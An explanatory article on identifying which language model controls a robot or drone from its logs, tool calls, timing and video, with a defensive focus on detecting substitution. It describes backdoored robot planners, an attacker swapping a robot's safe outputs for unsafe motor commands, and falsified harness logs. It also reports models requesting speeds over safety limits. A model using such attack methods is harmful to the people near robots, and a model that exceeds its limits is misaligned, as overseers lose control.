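# Identifying the language model that controls a robot or drone from its behaviour

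## How a language model controls a robot or drone, and how it can be replaced

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and generates text in response to its input. Since the early 2020s, engineers have also used these models to control robots and drones. The operator gives an instruction in ordinary words, the model determines what the machine should do, and other software carries it out. The model often runs in a provider's data centre, so the robot's owner sees only its replies. An *embodied language model* is a language model whose outputs cause a robot or drone to act.

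Identifying such a model from behaviour means working out which one is in control from what the machine does or what the model asks it to do. The problem exists because the model is easy to replace. *ROSClaw* (Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes software that connects language models to robots, in which changing one setting switches the model. The robot, the list of things it can do and its safety limits stay the same. An operator who tested a drone with one model could therefore be flying it with another, and the drone would look no different.

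### From an instruction to a movement

One test instruction in those experiments, for a small wheeled robot, was "Move forward 1 m." The operator types it into a chat window. The *harness* is the software that passes instructions and observations to a model and carries out the actions the model requests. It adds a list of the robot's sensors and controls, along with the robot's limits, here a top speed of 1 metre per second, and sends everything to the model. The model responds with a *tool call*, a structured request for a named function. Here the call might set the forward velocity to 0.2 metres per second.

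The request then goes to a *validator*, fixed code that allows or blocks each tool call before it reaches the machine. If the model had requested 2 metres per second, the validator would have blocked the call and returned the reason, and the model would have had to plan again. An allowed call goes to the motor controller, which turns the wheels. The model can then request the robot's measured position, check whether the robot has gone far enough, and send the next command. A *behavioural trace* is the time-ordered record of what the model observed, requested and caused in one run.

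A language model can control a drone in much the same way. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, built DroneServer, a connector through which any model that can make tool calls can fly an aircraft. The model sends a request such as "take off" or "fly to this point". The server checks the request against the vehicle's current state, limits on altitude and speed, and a geofence (a boundary the aircraft may not cross). If the request passes, the server sends a command to the autopilot, the onboard program that keeps the aircraft stable. Only the autopilot and a small relay computer were on board, while the models ran in their providers' clouds or on a laptop on the ground.

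The language model is much slower than the autopilot. It has to process a long prompt and then generate its reply one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, often across a network. DroneServer's list of functions alone is about 23,000 tokens long, and the harness sends it with every request. Cardenas and colleagues report that the model takes 1 to 3 seconds to compute each step, compared with 5 to 10 milliseconds to deliver a command to the robot. The wheeled robot could travel three metres at top speed while waiting for one reply.

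A hovering quadcopter can't wait for a language model to reply, because it stays level only while the autopilot keeps adjusting the motors. In Ramos Silva and Burke's system, the autopilot does this hundreds of times a second. At 200 times a second, for example, it would make 400 corrections during a two-second reply from the model. The model takes no part in these corrections. It has no clock and can let time pass only by making another function call.

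The autopilot mostly controls how a drone steadies itself in a gust, so this would probably look the same under any model. An investigator should expect to find a model's habits in which functions it requests, in what order and with what numbers, how often it checks a sensor, and what it does after a refusal.

### Models that output movements

Some robots use a different kind of model, a *vision-language-action model*, which takes camera images, the robot's joint readings and an instruction, and outputs movements. According to *VoxelSBFL* (2026), the output may be target positions for the joints, a position for the gripper, or a command to open or close it. A low-level controller turns those targets into joint movement, so the model does not quite control the motors directly, although people often describe it that way. The model does choose the motion itself, whereas a general language model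 would usually call a function that someone else wrote.

*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), an entry in a competition for simulated household robots, explains that developers make vision-language-action models by taking a model that already handles images and text and training it further to output robot actions. General language models control robots by choosing among learned skills, writing control code or directing a lower-level policy. One machine can use both kinds of model. The competition entry relied mainly on a vision-language-action model but sent 14 tasks to an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had solved some tasks that the main model could not.

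General language models also blur the boundary. In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026), they propose target positions for a robot and its gripper, and the harness checks whether the robot can reach them.

General language models are probably easier to replace than vision-language-action models. General models all write tool calls, and a harness can translate between their formats. A vision-language-action model has to produce outputs that suit a particular robot, so a replacement would often need training for the same body. This is becoming less of an obstacle, though. *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) points to newer cloud-served robot models that can each control many different bodies.

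### Five ways the model can change

The simplest change is an announced update, where the provider publishes a new version or the operator picks a different model, and the operator agrees to the switch. The operator already knows about the change and only needs to check whether the robot still behaves acceptably. Running the old and new models on the same tasks is a reasonable way to do this.

The other four changes are forms of *substitution*, which means replacing the approved model with a different model, or with an altered version of the same one, without the operator's approval.

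A provider may update a model without telling users. Qin and colleagues observe that providers retire and replace models on their own schedules, so the model behind a stable name can change "without anyone breaking a promise". Safety tests from the spring may therefore describe a model that is no longer running in the autumn.

A provider may also serve a cheaper model under the same name. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) formally define this problem for text services, where customers pay for an advertised model and can check only prompts and replies. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) adds the case of a customer who pays for a specially trained version and receives the base model. Bruckner (2026) cites recent audits of text services in which a substantial fraction of commercial endpoints (the network addresses that answer customers' requests) deviated from the vendor's reference weights,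 the numbers that make up the model. However, *API-TAIL* (2026) warns that a careless audit can mistake a legitimate choice about how to run a model for a substitution.

A dishonest provider may use a substitute model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* models a service that answers each request independently with the substitute, with probability *ρ*, and otherwise with the real model. Even a small *ρ* saves the provider money. If a robot's provider did the same, the chance that a task of *n* turns includes at least one reply from the substitute would be 1 − (1 − *ρ*)ⁿ. Tasks in the experiments of Cardenas and colleagues took 6 to 15 turns. With *ρ* at 0.1, the substitute would answer at least once in about 47% of six-turn tasks and 79% of fifteen-turn tasks, while nine in ten tool calls would still come from the approved model. A test that averages over a whole trace could easily miss the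 substitution.

An attacker may replace the model. *AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) studies this threat for software agents, which are language models that act through digital tools. In the paper, the attacker redirects requests to another model without changing the tools or the rest of the client's software. The attacker may also alter the model's instructions or sampling settings to hide the replacement.

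A robot that depends on a cloud model has a similar weak point. *SoK*, a survey of robot security and privacy (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), describes an experiment in which an attacker intercepted messages between a robot vacuum cleaner and its cloud model. The attacker could hide obstacles from the model or replace its safe outputs with unsafe motor commands. The experiment did not replace the model itself, but an attacker in the same position could presumably do so by forwarding the robot's requests to their own model.

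Finally, an attacker can tamper with a copy of the approved model by adding a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) reports successful attacks on robot planners in which an ordinary-looking command or something in the surroundings triggered a malicious sequence of actions. Other researchers, whose work Gong and colleagues summarise, hid backdoors in small add-on files for models that control robots, and found that corrupting the structured commands was more reliable than corrupting the model's written reasoning.

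A tampered copy is probably the hardest of the five to detect from behaviour, because it almost always behaves like the approved model. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* that attackers design good backdoors to preserve normal performance, so passing ordinary tests does not show that a model is trustworthy.

An *adversarial substitute* is a replacement installed by someone who wants it to pass as the approved model. The attacker's replacement and the tampered copy are both adversarial substitutes, and so is a cheaper model if its provider tries to disguise it.

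### Who would want to know, and what they can see

| Change | Who would want to detect it | What they can usually observe |
|---|---|---|
| Announced update | The operator; a safety assessor | Traces from both versions on the same tasks |
| Silent provider update | The operator | Tool calls, refusals and timings in the harness's log, but no weights |
| Cheaper model under the same name | The paying customer; an independent auditor | Replies and response times; the auditor may have a reference copy if the weights are public |
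| Attacker's replacement | The operator; the provider whose model the attacker displaced | The operator has the harness's log and network records; the provider has its own record of requests |
| Tampered copy | The operator who hosts it; the original developer | The model file itself, plus traces |

In most of these cases the operator can observe the most, because the harness can record every request the model makes, including those the validator blocks. An accident investigator depends on logs and update histories that, as Gong and colleagues point out, may be incomplete or inaccessible. An outside auditor may have only video. Amir, Flageat and Prorok (2025), in *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking*, use the term "Physical Observation Gap" for this problem, in which the observer gets a noisy, badly timed signal that the robot's mechanics have altered.

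How an observer can identify the model also depends on whether they can choose its tasks. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper on AI agents that attack computer systems, distinguishes *active* identification, where the investigator can send the model queries, from *passive* identification, where the investigator can only watch. The paper studies a passive setting that is also *blind*, meaning that the defender never reads the model's text and sees only what its tool use does to the system. Someone watching an unfamiliar drone from the ground would be in roughly the same position. An operator checking their own drone could give it a *probe*, a task designed to reveal which model is in control.

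Attackers have reasons to identify models too. *Known By Their Actions* (2026), a study of language models that operate web browsers, notes that an attacker who knows which model is running can craft inputs that exploit its known weaknesses. There is no obvious reason why the same would not apply to models that control robots.

### Fingerprints, watermarks and attestation

A *behavioural fingerprint* is a statistical description of a model's traces that helps to tell it from other models. It could include habits that nobody added for identification, such as the approved model on a warehouse robot nearly always reading the laser scanner before it turns. A *watermark* is a detectable pattern put into a model's outputs on purpose. For example, the developer could make the robot's movements carry a faint pattern that only the holder of a secret key can find. In *attestation*, the computer running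 the model issues a signed statement of which model file it loaded. This statement doesn't depend on how the robot behaves.

*Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *AdaptPrint* (2026) draw the same distinction between intrinsic traits and deliberately embedded signals. Researchers do not always use the terms consistently, and have published much the same technique as "fingerprinting" in one paper and "watermarking" in another. A watermark needs preparation before deployment, whereas a fingerprint can work on a model that nobody marked. However, a fingerprint gives a probability, not a cryptographic guarantee.

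Fingerprinting usually begins with *enrolment*, collecting reference traces from known models to compare with later traces. Suppose the warehouse operator enrols models A, B and C, and the provider then installs model D without telling the operator. In *closed-set identification*, the only possible answers are A, B and C, so the method will wrongly name one of them. *Open-set identification* also allows the answer "none of these", which is correct here.

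The method of Zhao and colleagues is closed-set because it picks the most likely model from a known list. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026), a study of coding agents, attempts the open-set task of separating registered models from unregistered ones. An operator worried about substitution generally needs the open-set version, because an attacker may use a model that isn't on the operator's list.

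### How mature the subject is

Robot security researchers have noticed the problem of model substitution but have done little work on it. A survey by Liu and colleagues lists it among the risks that cloud models bring to robots. The survey covers 58 attack records and 61 defence records up to 15 August 2026. The category that includes cloud models, networks and robot middleware appears in only 6 of the attacks and 2 of the defences, the lowest ratio of defences to attacks among the survey's twelve categories. Liu and colleagues caution that these counts measure research attention, not danger.

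In July 2026, Qin and colleagues wrote that they knew of no documented robotics incident in which the model had changed while its name stayed the same. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because few operators would have had any way to notice.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained a classifier to name the language model controlling a robot or drone and tested it on such machines. The closest work on robots relies on planted signals. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026) identifies a robot's control policy by a secret key, and Amir and colleagues detect a planted pattern from video of the robot moving.

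Cardenas and colleagues saw different models produce visibly different movements from the same command on the same robot, which is direct evidence that models differ in the way identification would require. The tests of identification itself come from browser agents, coding agents and text services. Those methods might transfer to robots fairly well where the investigator has the harness's log, because a robot's tool calls look much like any other agent's. The case for transfer is much weaker where the investigator has only video.

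## What a robot's records show about the model

Liu and colleagues describe how an instruction becomes a movement in several stages. The robot's software combines the instruction with sensor readings into a description of the surroundings. The model reasons about that description and forms a plan, the plan becomes a command, and the command moves the robot and changes its surroundings. An investigator can look for a model's characteristic patterns at any stage the robot exposes, but a vision-language-action model may not expose the middle stages.

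The table lists seven places to look, starting with the one closest to the model.

| Observation point | Features an investigator can compute | Who can usually see it |
|---|---|---|
| Written explanations | Length, wording, the reasons given | The operator and the provider; bystanders if the robot speaks |
| Tool calls and their parameters | Which tools, in what order, with what numbers | The operator and the provider |
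| Blocked requests | How many, how far over the limit, what the model tries next | The operator, if the harness logs them; the provider |
| Response times | Delay before each reply, gaps within a reply | The operator, the provider and anyone on the network path |
| Commanded velocities | Speed as a fraction of the limit, duration, turning | The operator |
| Measured position | Path, distance covered, pauses | The operator |
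| Outside video | Path, gestures, pauses | Anyone who can see the robot |

### The ROSClaw log

ROSClaw is a useful worked case because its log covers most of these points. It works through ROS 2, widely used software that lets the parts of a robot exchange messages. Cardenas and colleagues describe the boundary between model and robot as a contract with four parts:

- The *tool schemas* are machine-readable descriptions of the functions the model may call. ROSClaw has eight, including ones for sending a velocity, reading a sensor, setting a navigation goal and taking a camera picture.
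- The *observation normaliser* puts what the robot senses into a standard form. It can pass camera frames straight to the model, or have a second model describe them in text first. In the second case, an odd reading of the scene may come from the second model.
- The *validator* checks each request against the speed limits and a list of permitted functions.
- The *logger* adds an entry for every decision.

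The entry for step *t* is

ℓₜ = (t, oₜ, uₜ, dₜ, rₜ, yₜ)

where *t* is the time, *o* the observation the model received, *u* the action it requested, *d* the decision to allow or block, *r* the reason and *y* the outcome. The outcome is empty if the validator blocked the request.

Because the contract gives every model the same schemas, observation and limits, differences between two logs should come mostly from the models. One known exception is that each provider converts the tool list into its own internal format, which may affect behaviour. The model determines how to interpret the instruction, which tools to call and with what numbers, and what to do after a refusal. The harness sets the wording of error messages and the format of the model's memory, so a change in either is a clue about the harness.

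Each trial's log also includes the model's name, but this is weak evidence of which model was running, because the name would presumably stay the same if another model were substituted.

### Explanations and tool calls

ROSClaw's prompt asks the model to explain its reasoning, and a model's prose style is probably one of its more recognisable traits. But an adversary who substitutes another model could easily disguise its style by instructing it to write briefly or to imitate the approved model's phrasing, and the robot would work as well as before. Many harnesses could also discard the text after extracting the tool call.

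An explanation may not match what the robot did, either. In *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial robots and treated replies, tool calls, acknowledgements and observed motion as separate kinds of evidence. A planning model may propose an action that the robot never carries out. On some platforms, alternative branches of the software produce spoken replies and actions, so a single interaction may yield only one of them.

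Tool calls are closer to the behaviour that matters, and an attacker can't alter them freely without altering how the robot does its job. But the available tools limit what the calls reveal. In the wheeled-robot experiments, Cardenas and colleagues disabled two of the eight tools, so no model could show a preference for those. The log also depends on which tool the model uses. It contains a series of speeds and turns if the model sends velocities itself, but only a destination if the model sends a navigation goal and separate navigation software picks the route.

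### Why blocked requests matter

The validator blocks any velocity command above the limit, which is good for safety but removes evidence from the motion. If one model issues a command for 1.4 metres per second and another issues one for 3, the robot stands still in both cases. ROSClaw preserves the difference because its logger records each command before the harness executes or rejects it.

Here is an invented log for the small wheeled robot, which has a speed limit of 1.0 metre per second. The instruction at time zero is "Move forward 2 m as fast as you can."

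| Time (s) | Observation | Requested action | Decision | Reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Robot at 0 m | Read laser scanner | Allow | Permitted sensor | Clear for 4 m |
| 3.4 | Clear for 4 m | Drive at 1.4 m/s for 2 s | Block | Over 1.0 m/s | None |
| 5.1 | Request blocked | Drive at 1.2 m/s for 2 s | Block | Over 1.0 m/s | None |
| 7.0 | Request blocked | Drive at 0.9 m/s for 2 s | Allow | Within limit | Robot drives |
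| 10.9 | Drive finished | Read position | Allow | Permitted sensor | Robot at 1.7 m |

To compare this run with others, an investigator would turn it into a *feature vector*, a fixed-length list of numbers. Counting how often one kind of call follows another is one simple way to capture the order of tool calls.

| Feature | How to get it from the log | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Read, then drive | Count of such pairs | 1 |
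| Drive, then drive | Count of such pairs | 2 |
| Drive, then read | Count of such pairs | 1 |
| Requested speed as a fraction of the limit | Mean of 1.4, 1.2 and 0.9 | 1.17 |
| Blocks | Count of blocked requests | 2 |
| Retries after a block | Count of blocks followed by another drive request | 2 |
| Delay | Median of 1.6, 1.8, 1.7, 1.9 and 1.9 s | 1.8 s |

The vector is (1, 2, 1, 1.17, 2, 2, 1.8). The last delay needs a correction because the robot was driving for two of the 3.9 seconds between the final two entries, so only 1.9 seconds were due to the model and its server.

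Suppose a more cautious model reads the scanner, requests 0.9 metres per second straight away, and then checks the position. Its vector would be (1, 0, 1, 0.90, 0, 0, 1.8). The robot would make the same two-second drive, starting 3.6 seconds earlier. Someone watching a video would see two almost identical runs, and might think a slow network caused the longer pause. In the log, the models differ on four of the seven features.

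A finer description would separate retries that lower the speed from those that repeat the blocked command unchanged. Cardenas and colleagues found models stuck in loops of unchanged retries, which made up 19% of task failures. They also measure *overspeed severity* by dividing the requested forward speed and turning speed by their respective limits and taking the larger result. The first blocked request above would score 1.4. Their other descriptors include the variety of tools a model uses and how much it writes, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the models so that no feature dominates because of its units.

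The instruction above could easily lead a model to request too much speed, so one run isn't enough to identify the model. An investigator would need to compare many runs from different models, using the same tasks and the same prompt. Cardenas and colleagues saw more blocked requests when they removed the numerical limits from the model's prompt, so an edited prompt could be mistaken for a new model.

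### Response times

As the ROSClaw timings showed, most of the delay in a robot's replies comes from the model and its server, not from the connection to the robot. That delay depends on the hardware, how busy the server is and how long the reply is, as well as on the model.

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, measured how well timing identifies the model behind a text service. They ran ten open models on their own server and recorded the encrypted traffic without decrypting it. From packet timing alone, a classifier identified the right model 66.5% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Adding packet sizes, bursts and other features raised this to 95.7%. Anyone on the network path could collect the same data, even without access to the robot or its logs.

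Pouryousef and colleagues interpret the result as a fingerprint of the whole serving system. The features most useful for identification described how the server splits a streamed reply into packets, which another provider could do differently for the same model. The kind of task also affects the traffic. With the model held fixed, the response traffic alone was enough 67.4% of the time to identify which of six categories a prompt belonged to. A robot that switches from patrolling to answering visitors' questions might therefore show new delays even if its model hasn't changed. Tool calls are also usually much shorter than the replies in these tests, so a robot's traffic may contain less to measure.

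Caching is another complication. A server can store its work on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when the same text arrives again. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a study of text models, says this shortens the delay without changing the probabilities from which the model draws its answer. In that study, 13.4% of requests were reported as cache hits. Hits should be common with robots, because a robot's harness sends the same long list of tools with every request. If a provider turned caching on, the approved model would suddenly look faster.

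The serving system can also change what the model writes. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and different graphics processors and serving programs use different orders. Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, asked the same model on different systems whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. The probability of "yes" was 38% on one system and 56% on another, which changed the most likely answer.

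Wimbauer and colleagues tested their method on small open models, using 30 combinations of serving program, attention software (which carries out one of the model's main calculations) and processor. The method identified every component correctly when the model always gave its most likely answer. At a moderate level of random sampling, it identified the serving program correctly 76% of the time and the processor 59%, compared with 25% and 33% for guessing. The method needs reference copies of each system, which an outsider can't build for a proprietary service.

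Moving the approved model to new hardware could occasionally change which tool call a robot's model chooses when two are almost equally likely. The effect is probably small compared with ordinary randomness, since Cardenas and colleagues ran their models with sampling switched on. A very sensitive detector could still raise an alarm after a hardware upgrade. A sudden change in delay is a reason to examine the tool calls, but on its own it is poor evidence that someone has replaced the model.

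### From command to movement

Commanded velocities are the last records in which the model's own numbers may appear directly, and only if the model sends velocities itself. After that, the robot's controller and mechanics determine how it moves, so how straight it drives depends mostly on its wheels. For simple commands in the ROSClaw experiments, the wheeled robot's measured position was off by 0.06 to 0.19 metres across all four models. Cardenas and colleagues conclude that the models differ in planning and tool use, but hardly at all in how accurately the robot carries out a command.

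Commercial robots often have more software between the model and the motors. In the robots that Huang and colleagues studied, a large model makes the plan and a translation layer converts it into one of the manufacturer's built-in skills. A small execution model and the controllers then produce the motion.

The translation layer can turn the large model's output into an action the model didn't choose. In one case, a user asked a Unitree G1 humanoid for a piece of Python code containing the words "straight_punch", and explained that the function only printed text. The large model wrote the code correctly, but the translation layer matched those words to a built-in skill, and the robot threw a punch. An investigator with only a video would wrongly blame the large model for the punch.

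Huang and colleagues found 78 cases of this kind, compared with 1,310 in which the large model itself had misread the user or invented a request. These figures don't show how often such errors occur in everyday use, because the tests were designed to find unrequested actions.

Other parts of a commercial robot probably mask the model more routinely. The G1 has a list of 23 built-in actions, so two models that would otherwise gesture quite differently may trigger the same one. Robots also wave or nod by default in response to many unrelated prompts, and the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, responded to nearly every input with an action. On the Booster K1 humanoid, the number of mismatches between request and action ranged from 0 to 140 across personas that shared the same 19 actions, so an owner could change the robot's behaviour a great deal by changing the persona setting.

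Cameras miss many of the model's commands. Huang and colleagues found that a motion-capture system detected only 831 of 1,783 actions commanded on the G1. Another 97 were of a kind that motion capture doesn't register. The remaining 855 failed because the robot was in the wrong state, for example sitting down when the command was to walk. Ordinary video would probably detect no more. When a robot stays still, the model may have refused, the validator may have blocked its command, or the body may have been unable to follow it.

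### Protecting the records

Logs are the best evidence available, so an attacker who replaces a model has good reason to edit them. A common protection is a *hash chain*, in which the software computes a short digest of each entry together with the previous entry's digest, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. Li (2026), in *Traceable World State*, built such a log for robots, recording changes in the robot's estimate of its surroundings. On 103 simulated runs of a G1 robot, it detected all 412 corruptions Li introduced and used 1.72% more storage than a plain log.

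However, an attacker who can rewrite the whole log can compute a new, consistent chain. Li notes that detecting this requires something the attacker cannot alter, such as a digital signature or a copy of the final digest held elsewhere.

A hash chain also can't reveal that an entry was false or missing from the start. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a coding agent's harness write false records in 28 runs, leaving out a reply in half and inventing a sentence in the rest. The hash chain passed verification every time. In all 16 agent frameworks they examined, only the harness wrote the record. ROSClaw's log only allows additions, but the layer that handles the model's requests also writes the log.

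Records can lose evidence even when there is no attacker. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, rejects any reply that contains several tool calls at once, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found rejected calls missing from 19 of 28 runs with one model. A robot harness that did the same would lose the kind of evidence that distinguished the two models in the worked example.

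Their remedy is to keep a second record, outside the harness, of everything that passes between the harness and the model. Comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. On a robot, the motor controller or autopilot already keeps a separate log, but blocked requests never reach it, so the second record would have to be made between the model and the harness. The provider's own copy could serve as this record, unless the provider is suspected of swapping the model.

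In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Yue Zhao and colleagues (2026) distinguish a log's integrity (nobody has changed its entries) from its completeness (it contains every event). A single reliable record can disprove the claim that an agent always followed a rule, but proving the claim requires evidence that no action is missing from the log. To check that a deployed agent is the documented one, they propose that each run's record identify the model, the version of the tool schemas and the version of each control, such as the validator.

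The EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for certain products. Yue Zhao and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A robot's log could probably meet the requirement and still omit the requests that the validator blocked.

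## Measuring how much models differ on the same robot

A robot's records can identify its model only if different models behave differently and each model behaves much the same way from run to run. The ROSClaw experiments tested this with four general language models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model controlled a TurtleBot3 (the small wheeled robot from the earlier examples), a four-legged Unitree Go2 and a humanoid Unitree G1. On any one robot, all four models had the same prompts, tools and safety limits.

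Cardenas and colleagues used 40 tasks, with ten trials per condition in most comparisons. The tasks included structured tasks with a definite right outcome, safety tasks that encourage the model to break a rule, and open-ended tasks such as "Do a little dance".

### Completing tasks

The table gives the percentage of structured tasks that each model completed. The legged robots had fewer tasks because some didn't suit their bodies.

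| Robot | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot (20 tasks) | 86.5% | 82.3% | 79.0% | 66.8% |
| Four-legged robot (14 tasks) | 83.0% | 79.5% | 75.5% | 61.5% |
| Humanoid (10 tasks) | 76.5% | 73.0% | 68.0% | 54.0% |

The models rank in the same order on all three robots, but the top three are close together, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap on every robot.

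The models differed more on harder tasks. On direct commands to the wheeled robot, completion rates ranged from 83.8% for Llama 4 to 97.5% for Claude. On tasks with several steps, they ranged from 46% to 74%.

The models also failed in different ways. Llama 4 sent a badly formed parameter, such as text where the robot needed a number for speed, in 38% of its failures, compared with 8% of Claude's. Loops of unchanged retries made up 31% of Llama 4's failures and 4% of Claude's. On the humanoid, some movements need a special kind of request that the robot carries out over time. Llama 4 sent an ordinary message instead in 41% of its failed trials, while Claude used the right kind of request in 94% of the tasks that needed it.

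An investigator with the log could probably learn more from these errors than from the completion rate. But developers work hard to remove malformed tool calls, so a later version of Llama might not make them.

### "Shake and bake"

The clearest differences came from a vague instruction. Cardenas and colleagues told the wheeled robot to "Shake and bake", starting from the same position each time:

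- Claude turned the robot back and forth at 0.8 radians per second (about 46 degrees), then drove it forward at 0.5 metres per second. It seems to have treated "shake" and "bake" as two separate steps.
- GPT-5.2 moved the robot forwards and backwards four times at 0.3 metres per second, without turning.
- Gemini drove and turned at the same time, at changing speeds, so that the robot traced a spiral.
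- Llama 4 sent one command, to drive forward at 0.5 metres per second for one second.

All of these speeds were within the limit, so the robot moved at the speed each model requested. Someone watching from across the room could have told the four runs apart. But for a direct command such as "Move forward 1 m", the paths would have looked nearly identical.

The models also responded differently to "Do a little dance". Claude alternated its turns, Gemini drove in a widening circle and Llama 4 pivoted once. However, the published paths are only one representative example per model. They show that models can interpret the same words very differently, but not how often each would repeat its interpretation, which would also be needed to identify a model.

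Some of the differences came from how the models process images rather than how they plan. On tasks that used the camera, the best and worst models were 34 percentage points apart when each handled images in its own way. The gap fell to 18 points when one shared vision model described the images to all four in text. The model controlling a robot may therefore be harder to identify if the robot's harness describes images this way.

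### Requests that the validator blocked

An *out-of-policy attempt* is a prompt on which the model requests at least one action that the validator blocks. Each model received 100 prompts on the wheeled robot (ten safety tasks, ten times each) and 50 prompts on each of the other robots.

| Model | Wheeled robot (95% interval) | Four-legged robot | Humanoid | Blocked requests per prompt, wheeled robot |
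|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9% (4.7–16.4) | 12% | 14% | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14% (8.4–22.2) | 16% | 20% | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31% (22.5–40.9) | 34% | 38% | 0.78 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43% (33.5–53.0) | 48% | 54% | 1.21 |

The validator stopped all of these requests, so none reached the motors. Llama 4's rate on the wheeled robot was 4.8 times GPT-5.2's. Differences this large would be very unlikely if the models all behaved alike (p < 0.000001). Without Llama 4, the weakest model, the highest rate was still 3.4 times the lowest (p = 0.0004).

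Once a model had made one forbidden request, it tended to make more. Prompts with any blocks had an average of 2.0 blocks for GPT-5.2, 2.3 for Claude, 2.5 for Gemini and 2.8 for Llama 4 (the last column divided by the first). The four were more alike on this measure, so they differed mainly in how often they broke the rules at all. Llama 4 also exceeded the speed limit by more, with a median overspeed severity of 1.57, or 57% over the limit, compared with 1.22 for GPT-5.2.

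The models ranked in the same order on all three robots, but the difference between the two most cautious, GPT-5.2 and Claude, could easily be chance on the wheeled robot (p = 0.29). Across all three robots, GPT-5.2 made 22 attempts in 200 prompts and Claude made 32. If the two models were equally cautious, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in seven, according to a standard test.

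Even these results are probably less certain than they appear, because the 100 prompts were ten tasks repeated ten times, and a model that mishandles a task once is likely to do so again. Ten new safety tasks might produce quite different rates.

A large difference in rates can also be of little help in identifying a model. Suppose an investigator knows that one of the four models is running, with each equally likely, and tries one safety prompt. The best strategy is to guess Llama 4 if the validator blocks something and GPT-5.2 if it doesn't. This strategy would be right about a third of the time, compared with a quarter for random guessing.

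More prompts would help, but some pairs of models are much harder to tell apart than others. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 9% and 31%, an investigator would need about 50 independent prompts for each model. Detecting the difference between 9% and 14% would take more than 600 for each model.

Several features together should work better than one. Claude completed the most tasks, while GPT-5.2 made the fewest forbidden requests, so the two measures rank the models differently.

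### Between-model and within-model variance

*Between-model variance* is how much the models' averages differ, and *within-model variance* is how much the runs of a single model differ. Runs of the same model can differ even when the instruction is the same, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random.

The *intraclass correlation* combines the two:

ICC = σ²(between) / (σ²(between) + σ²(within))

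The correlation would be 1 if each model always requested a single speed, different from the other models', because all of the variance would then be between models. It would be 0 if every model's speeds were spread over the same range.

Cardenas and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.74 (95% interval 0.58 to 0.85), which means that about 74% of the variance was between models and 26% within them. They describe between-model variance as approximately three times within-model variance, consistent with the ratio of about 2.8 calculated from 0.74/0.26. The ends of the interval give ratios of 1.4 and 5.7.

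Under a common guideline, used in *Reliability of a Wearable Motion Tracking System for the Clinical Evaluation*, values from 0.5 to 0.75 are moderate and values from 0.75 to 0.9 are good. The ROSClaw result could fall in either range.

It isn't clear exactly what the 0.74 measures. Cardenas and colleagues used a form called ICC(2,1), which researchers often use to check whether several judges give the same people similar scores. *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* gives the underlying model as

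xᵢⱼ = μ + sᵢ + rⱼ + eᵢⱼ

where *μ* is the overall average, *sᵢ* is how far subject *i* differs from it, *rⱼ* is how generous judge *j* is, and *eᵢⱼ* is what remains. ICC(2,1) is the variance of *s* divided by the total variance of *s*, *r* and *e*. In the robot experiment the subjects are presumably the models, but the "judges" could be tasks or repeated trials. The paper also leaves open which behaviour supplied the scores.

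The figure of 0.74 measures how well a model's behaviour repeats on the same task if the judges are trials, or how well it carries over to different tasks if the judges are tasks. Carrying over is harder and would be more useful to an investigator. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) recommends calculating three forms of the statistic and comparing them, because a gap between them reveals systematic differences between the judges. Doing this with the ROSClaw logs would help show whether some tasks raise or lower every model's score.

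### Averaging several runs

Averaging makes random variation matter less. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of *n* runs from the reliability *r* of one run:

rₙ = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With *r* = 0.74 and *n* = 5, this is 3.70/3.96, or about 0.93. The ends of the reported interval give 0.87 and 0.97. Five runs would therefore measure a model much more consistently than one.

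The formula assumes that the runs are comparable and that their random errors are independent. Five runs in the same cluttered room might all include the same sensor fault, which averaging wouldn't remove.

### Why 0.74 is not an identification accuracy

The intraclass correlation of 0.74 describes how variance divides up across the whole group of models. It doesn't mean that an investigator could name the right model 74% of the time, and it doesn't show whether any particular pair of models can be told apart.

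For example, suppose four models have average scores of 0, 0, 0 and 4 on some measure, and the variance within each model is 1.4. The variance between the averages is 4, so the intraclass correlation is 4/5.4, or 0.74. An investigator could usually recognise the fourth model but would have to guess among the other three. If each model's scores follow a bell curve, the investigator would identify the correct model about 48% of the time.

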